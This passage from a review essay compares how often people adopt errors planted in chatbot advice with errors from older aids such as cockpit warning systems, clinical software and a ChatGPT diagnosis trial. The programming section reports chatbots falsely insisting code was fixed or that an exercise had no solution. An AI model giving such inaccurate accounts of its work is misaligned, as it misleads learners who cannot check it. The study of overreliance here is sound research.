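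Several studies suggest that such feedback helps. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people had to find the correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time with an ordinary assistant, and 84% and 64% of the time with two assistants that also asked them to judge tests. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) examined a tool that shows a program's values while the user edits it. On one task, three participants without the tool accepted suggestions that were mostly correct, and one of them never ran the code. One faulty suggestion began with a false comment that the program settled ties alphabetically, which would give a reader who trusted it no reason to test a tie.

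People who can't read or run code don't have this advantage. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users judged AI-written code from plain-language explanations. The researchers encouraged them to distrust the AI and gave them an incentive to do so, which makes blind faith a less likely explanation for any errors they made. The researchers suggest that people may judge code more reliably when it is presented in some form other than prose.

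However, a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. A student could ask for a program that calculates the price of the coat and get one that adds £40, subtracts £40 and prints 200. To see the mistake, someone has to know that the answer should be 192, which a beginner doesn't know. In the Auckland course, the teachers had already put the correct answers into the hidden tests.

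Some faults also escape tests:

- **Untested cases:** a program can handle every ordinary list and fail on an empty one, or on a tie.
- **Faults that depend on luck:** one bug planted in Auckland left a counter without a starting value. In C, the counter may happen to start at zero, in which case the program gives the right result.
- **Faults that don't affect the output:** a program can return the right answer while leaving a security hole.
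- **Wrong tests:** if a model misunderstands the task, it may write a test that expects the same wrong result as its code.

The hidden tests could catch every planted bug that Pădurean and colleagues showed students, because the system discarded any buggy program that passed them. The study's success rates therefore apply to the kind of error for which feedback is most useful. An experiment on other errors would need to plant bugs that pass all the tests students can see, then check the finished programs with additional hidden tests.

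### When the chatbot contradicts the evidence

A chatbot can also convince students not to trust the feedback. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a beginner who had to repair a faulty program. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed that the program had no fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution. Another student ran the chatbot's code and got an error message they couldn't understand, while the chatbot insisted that it had already fixed the problem. These were natural errors by individual chatbots, so they don't show how often this happens, but they show why an error message alone may not be enough for someone who can't interpret it.

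A chatbot tutor can also fail to notice students' own mistakes. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied children who built programs from coloured blocks in the language Scratch while Google's Gemini watched their screens and talked to them. In the classroom part of the study, the researchers classified 1,170 replies. Gemini missed an existing mistake in 371 of them, or 31.7%. But nearly half of the replies came when there was no mistake to discuss, and a few more reported mistakes that didn't exist. Of the 555 replies that could have identified a real mistake, 67% missed it. One uncorrected mistake can account for several replies, so Gemini didn't necessarily miss two-thirds of the children's mistakes.

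These natural errors differ from most planted ones because the wrong idea starts with the learner. If a child puts the blocks in the wrong order and Gemini approves, the child's answer stays the same, so neither a switching rate nor a count of lost correct answers would show any harm. Yet the child has missed a chance to learn and has a new reason to believe the mistake. Researchers could study this by having a tutor randomly correct or praise the same faulty program.

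### Programming without the chatbot

Few of these programming studies measure what students can do alone afterwards. Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos (2025), in *Between Tool and Trouble*, studied an exam in which 20 beginners wrote a program with AI help and then extended it without any. Students found the AI helpful for understanding code and felt more confident with it, but reported difficulty when they had to continue alone. The AI may not have caused this difficulty, since extending a program may be harder than writing the first version, and no group did both parts without AI.

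The Auckland students said that the planted bugs gave them useful practice in reading and repairing code. They may be right, but every student got the same kind of exercise and none took a debugging test alone afterwards. A teacher could check by giving a random half of the class code with planted bugs and the other half correct code, then asking everyone to repair an unfamiliar program without AI. That test should include some bugs that don't trigger an error message, because students who have always seen a failed test before looking for a bug may not have learned to question code that appears to work.

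## Comparison with older decision aids

Long before ChatGPT, researchers planted errors in advice from cockpit warning systems, prescribing software and programs that sort images or text into categories. This advice was usually a few words long, and users could not discuss it with the system. If people adopted those errors about as often as they adopt a chatbot's, fluent prose and conversation may matter less than they seem to, whereas a much lower rate would suggest that chatbots have made people more likely to adopt errors.

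### False prompts in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people on simulated flights with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or they passed a waypoint on a map. For half of them, an aid announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always right.

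The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no prompt when the students needed to act, so anyone who relied on it made an omission error. On the other six, it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted, and anyone who followed it made a commission error. Following a false prompt is the closest equivalent to adopting a chatbot's planted error.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (2.44 of 6 on average), compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students obeyed 65% of the false prompts (3.92 of 6). Only one obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the averages imply 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also gives a 41% error rate.

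The 65% has no measured baseline, because students without the aid had no prompts to follow. But few people would respond unprompted to a gauge with a normal reading, so coincidence probably explains very little of the figure.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its prompts were right when 94% were. Those who thought it gave more wrong prompts followed fewer of the wrong ones, though they may have thought so because they had caught more. Like the students who rated a chatbot adviser 2.5 out of 7 and still took its advice, they could doubt the aid in general but follow a particular prompt.

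Students with the aid still responded correctly to about five more of the 100 events than students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students without it. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. By the same calculation, Shaw and Nave's chatbot would have remained useful until it was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles, largely because people did so badly on them without help.

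Professional pilots made the same mistake in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded them before the flight that an engine fire has five indicators besides the computer's warning message. When a false warning appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

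### Doctors, nurses and clinical software

Clinical decision-support software suggests diagnoses, checks prescriptions or interprets test results. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on how it can mislead its users. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the numbers for the four studies that could be pooled. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%), compared with 172 of 407 in the control groups (42%).

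After weighting the studies, Goddard puts the risk ratio at 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), meaning that wrong advice made wrong decisions about 26% more common. The ratio is also 1.26 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where 54.2% of answers were wrong without a chatbot and 68.5% were wrong when people had access to one set to give wrong answers. The exact match is luck, since participants could ignore the chatbot and the tasks have little in common, but it shows that a headline rate of 79.8% can look ordinary when the effect is expressed as a risk ratio.

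The pooled figure comes from four studies, too few to check whether researchers had left null results unpublished. In one of the four, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders, so the control group saw orders in a different format rather than working without advice. Few of the studies set out to measure the effect of wrong advice, and they rarely reported how often the software was right.

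Goddard prefers to count "negative consultations", in which a clinician gives up a right answer after using the software. This avoids blaming the software for mistakes the clinician would have made anyway. In four other studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Those figures are shares of all cases, including ones where the clinician was wrong to begin with. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues (2005), clinicians had the right answer in 29% of cases before using the system and lost it in 7%, so they gave up about a quarter of their right answers. They still had the right answer in 50% of cases afterward.

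People make these mistakes in real hospitals too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (heart tracings) that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. A quarter is far below the rate for false prompts in the cockpit, perhaps because doctors know this software makes mistakes or because they can read the tracing themselves.

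The clinical experiment most like a modern planted-error study used a fake AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

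Experience helped a good deal, but even the experts misread more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Each suggestion was only a category, so a persuasive explanation can't have caused these errors. The experiment doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion.

### Advice from people and algorithms

In judge-advisor experiments, the advice has nearly always come from another person. Jones and colleagues cite several in which people relied more on advisers who had been accurate. In some, people adjusted to an adviser's quality without seeing the right answers, for example when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. The students who talked to a language model without feedback didn't adjust in this way. Perhaps a bad adviser is easy to spot when a guess is wildly wrong, but harder to spot when it is a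 language model that can give a plausible argument for almost anything.

Studies of advice from computers seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people relied less on an algorithm than on a person, a pattern called algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, which is called algorithm appreciation.

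The two findings can both be right, because people's reliance depends on the task and on how they see the algorithm. Fu and Hanaki cite Castelo and colleagues (2019), who found stronger aversion for subjective tasks than for objective ones. Nearly all planted-error experiments use questions with an objective answer, so appreciation is more relevant to them. Expertise also matters, since in several studies experts relied less on an algorithm than on non-experts.

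These experiments compare machines with people, so they can't show whether chatbots are worse than older aids. They also mostly measure how much weight people give to advice in general, not how often people adopt errors.

### Forty-four physicians with ChatGPT

A recent trial tested a chatbot on diagnosis, the kind of work that clinical software was built for. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the results. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary medical resources or both. For a random half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate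 errors in three cases.

Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, it was 18.3 points.

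If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of an error, because only three cases contained one. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those people, their overall scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points.

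But all these figures compare wrong advice with right advice. Qazi and colleagues had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may exist because good recommendations helped the other physicians. In Westbrook's study, the older system raised the share of right answers by 21 points. If good advice from ChatGPT helped as much, bad advice left physicians only about 7 points worse off than they would have been alone, compared with 12 points in Goddard's pooled studies.

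The fairest older comparison is the mammogram experiment, because it has the same kind of baseline. The least experienced radiologists gave correct ratings more often after right suggestions than after wrong ones by about 60 points, and the most experienced by 37. The estimates for ChatGPT, 28 to 37 points, are no higher. However, the radiologists had to look at the suggestion, while the physicians using ChatGPT could ignore theirs, and the physicians were scored on diagnostic reasoning rather than on correct ratings.

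Physicians in the trial still adopted some planted errors after 20 hours of training. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

### Why the published rates don't line up

The best-known figures for chatbots and older aids don't all measure the same thing. The 65% for the cockpit and the 79.8% for reasoning puzzles are shares of wrong advice that people followed. The 26% for clinical software is a relative increase in wrong decisions, and the 14 points for the physicians are a difference in scores. Comparing the 79.8% with the 26% therefore doesn't show that people are about three times as gullible with a chatbot as with clinical software.

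Adoption rates with the same denominator can still reflect different amounts of influence, because some people would make the planted error without any advice. Perhaps half of people without a chatbot would give the tempting wrong answer to a reasoning puzzle, but hardly anyone in a cockpit would take the action a false prompt calls for if the prompt were absent. An adoption rate of 65% in the cockpit may therefore reflect more influence than 79.8% on the puzzles.

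The share of wrong advice also varies widely. It was 12 in 100 events in the cockpit, 12 of the last 40 mammograms, half the physicians' cases, half the puzzles given to Shaw and Nave's participants, and nearly every reply in the film studies. If people are less vigilant when errors are rare, as research on visual search suggests, the older experiments made adopting wrong advice more likely than most of the chatbot ones did.

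Whether people can avoid the advice matters too. The cockpit prompts appeared whether or not the student wanted them, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot on only about half the trials.

People using older decision aids often had another task to do at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and a manual task competes for their attention. The joystick task in the cockpit experiment never stopped, so a student who missed a gauge may have been looking at the target. People in chatbot experiments usually have nothing else to do, so when they adopt an error, distraction is a less likely reason than trust, lack of knowledge or unwillingness to make the effort.

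This is also why most chatbot research has no close match for omission errors. A chatbot that answers questions isn't monitoring for problems. The equivalent would be a user asking a chatbot to check a contract, then missing a bad clause because the chatbot didn't mention it. Few researchers have deliberately left out such warnings to test this.

### The same studies as accuracy loss

Expressing results as accuracy loss removes some of these differences, so the table does this for the studies that allow it. The last column divides the loss by unaided accuracy to show what share of people's right answers was lost. The figures for Marcoccia and colleagues are for unpaid participants, and those for Kim and colleagues are for the medical questions with plain replies.

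| Study | Wrong advice | Could people avoid it? | Correct without the aid | Correct when the aid was wrong | Accuracy loss | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, missing prompts | 12 of 100 events | No | 97% | 59% | 38 points | 39% |
| Skitka, false prompts | 12 of 100 events | No | Not measured | 35% | Not possible; at most 65 points | – |
| Goddard, four pooled studies | Rarely stated | Varied | 58% | 46% | 12 points | 20% |
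| Goddard, negative consultations | Rarely stated | Varied | 29% in one study | Not separated | Not possible | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 50 | No | Not measured | 20% to 46% | Not possible | – |
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | Half | No | About 56% | About 40% | About 16 points | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Half | Yes | 46% | 32% | 14 points; about 27 per consultation | 31% |
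| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | Nearly all | No | 27% | 7% | 20 points | 74% |
| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | Half | No | 65% | 33% | 32 points | 49% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Yes | Not measured | Not separated | Not possible | – |

For the hotel reviews, people received only a label, "fake" or "genuine", from an older kind of program that sorts text into categories. The figures in the row depend on the assumption that people were as accurate at first on the reviews with wrong advice as on all the reviews.

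The losses overlap, at 12, 16 and 38 points for the older aids and 14, 20 and 32 for the chatbots. If the false cockpit prompts had a baseline close to 100%, as seems likely, a 1990s aid had the largest loss in the table.

The last column looks worse for chatbots. People lost between 20% and 39% of their right answers to the older aids, and between 31% and 74% to the chatbots. Part of this gap comes from the questions. The 74% comes from a test of film details that most people couldn't remember, so some of their right answers were lucky guesses that anyone might abandon. In the medical study, people with the chatbot searched the web far less, so the loss includes the benefit of the searches they skipped. That is a real drawback of having a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that its errors were more convincing than the older aids' errors.

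Six convertible results can't settle the matter, especially when each comes from a different task, but they are enough to reject the idea that people checked computer advice until chatbots arrived.

### The same task with a different adviser

Experiments that keep the task the same and change only the adviser or the format are better evidence, and a few exist from both periods.

The study of nurses used the same kind of errors in both formats. Nurses missed 38 of 72 in the computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 in the handwritten ones. The difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the result of an older cockpit study that Aviation Today mentions. In that study, 75% of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a paper checklist. Neither computer aid could hold a conversation, so moving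 information from paper to a computer may be enough to make people check it less.

More recent experiments have varied what the chatbot adds to a bare answer. With the fictional chatbot Theta, an explanation made people only slightly more likely to follow a wrong answer, and in Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines, the bare verdict accounted for most of the chatbot's influence. These results suggest that a chatbot that gave only bare answers, roughly as a 1990s decision aid did, would mislead people nearly as often as one that explains itself.

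Jones and colleagues' comparison of conversations with one-line hints suggests the opposite. Students were much more likely to give up an answer after a conversation than after a hint. The two results may differ because the students had already chosen an answer they felt sure of and needed a reason to abandon it. Theta's users hadn't committed to an answer and mostly didn't know the right one, so a bare answer may have been enough. If so, chatbots should mislead people about as much as older aids do on questions people can't answer, and more than older aids do on questions where people start out right.

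Studies that compare chatbots with people are less useful for comparing chatbots with older decision aids. In one, GPT-5 persuaded more people than human advisers did, and in another, students gave more weight to ChatGPT than to other students. Neither study included an older decision aid, so a simple program that gave the same answers might have had the same advantage over a person.

### What chatbots may add

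There is good reason to expect people to adopt errors from chatbots more often than from older aids. An older aid couldn't justify its errors. The false fire warning, for example, came with no explanation of why the other five indicators looked normal. A chatbot can explain away a conflict like that, and can keep doing so as long as the user keeps asking.

Conversation may also weaken people's resistance to machines. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Maggioni and Rossignoli (2023) in which talking with a robot reduced algorithm aversion, and Castelo and colleagues found that making an algorithm seem more human reduced aversion for subjective tasks. If aversion used to keep some people from following bad computer advice, they may be more likely to follow it when it comes from a friendly chatbot.

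A chatbot answers questions on almost anything, so users have much less chance to learn where it fails. A cardiologist who uses software every day to read heart tracings, by contrast, can learn which mistakes it makes. Chatbot users may also carry trust from one subject to another, as the Tanzanian pupils did when they believed a robot's false sums because it had been right about harder problems. A chatbot that is no more misleading than older software could still cause more wrong answers because people ask it about more things.

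The opposing argument rests mostly on how easily older aids misled people. The students in the cockpit experiment knew that the gauges were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't, and they could check it by glancing at the same screen. The pilots knew what a real fire looked like, and the radiologists were doing their own jobs. None of them were given reasons for the advice, yet they followed most of the false advice. Checking a chatbot's answer about a film or a drug usually takes far more effort, so on this view high adoption rates for chatbot errors need no new explanation.

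The remedies also have much in common. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, neither adding the word "Verify" to every prompt nor having students work in pairs changed how many false prompts they obeyed. Students who were taught that people tend to obey false prompts, and how to avoid it, obeyed 2.59 of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 when the researchers only told them that they must verify. The pattern is much the same with chatbots, where a general reminder like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does little and more specific warnings look more promising.

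Making people think before they accept advice seems to help with generative AI as well as with older decision aids. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions even when they would have chosen better alone. Designs that forced them to think reduced this more than ordinary explanations did, though people found the most effective designs frustrating. Ghosh and colleagues then tested the idea on generative AI by having 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Asking about the assumptions behind the plan reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more demanding, but people thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed.

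Mistakes that respond to similar remedies may still have different causes, because a check by a second person or a moment's thought could reduce many kinds of mistake. The cockpit setting was harder in one way, because the students were busy with the joystick. Someone can adopt an error because a moving target distracted them or because they read a chatbot's argument carefully and believed it, and the same warning may not help in both cases.

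There is therefore decent evidence that conversation with a chatbot can talk people out of answers they were sure of, which a bare hint usually can't do. No direct evidence so far supports the broader claim that people adopt chatbot errors more often than errors from older aids. *Augmentation or erosion?* reaches a similar view of medicine. It considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

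### A head-to-head experiment

To settle the question, a researcher would need to give people the same wrong answers in an old format and a new one. The questions should be ones where few people choose the planted answer unaided, so that coincidence doesn't swamp the result. Chance would then put each participant in one of four groups:

- no aid
- a bare answer, such as "£200"
- the same answer with a fixed written explanation
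- a live conversation with a model that defends the same answer

All the aids should have the same name and description, so that people don't trust one more because it is labeled "AI". Everyone with an aid should see its answer. Within each group, the aid should be wrong on about a tenth of the questions for half the participants and on half the questions for the rest. A random half of each group should also do a tracking task while answering. Asking some participants for their own answer before they see the aid's would show whether conversation makes a difference mainly for people who already have an answer to defend.

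If older aids and chatbots produce the same bias, the accuracy loss should be about equal for the bare answer, the explanation and the conversation. If giving reasons adds to the bias, the loss should rise sharply from the bare answer to the explanation and change little from the explanation to the conversation. If only conversation adds to it, the loss should be larger in the conversation group than in the other two.

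If 60% of people adopt the error from a bare answer and 70% adopt it from a conversation, the experiment would need about 350 people in each of those two groups, with one critical error per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people to test whether the difference depends on the error rate or the tracking task.

This design does not test the effect of the assistant's breadth, which needs a separate experiment. Before the critical questions, half the participants could spend 20 minutes getting good help from the same assistant on unrelated tasks, such as planning a meal or rewriting an email. If they then adopt more errors about percentages or medicine than people who used the assistant only for those subjects, trust has spread from one kind of task to another, which single-purpose software rarely allowed.

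A cheaper option would be to repeat the physician trial with two more groups, one with no aid and one with a plain list of the same recommended diagnoses, like those older diagnostic software produced. The group with no aid would provide the missing baseline. The group with the list would show whether ChatGPT's reasoning had misled the physicians or whether the name of the wrong disease was enough to mislead them.
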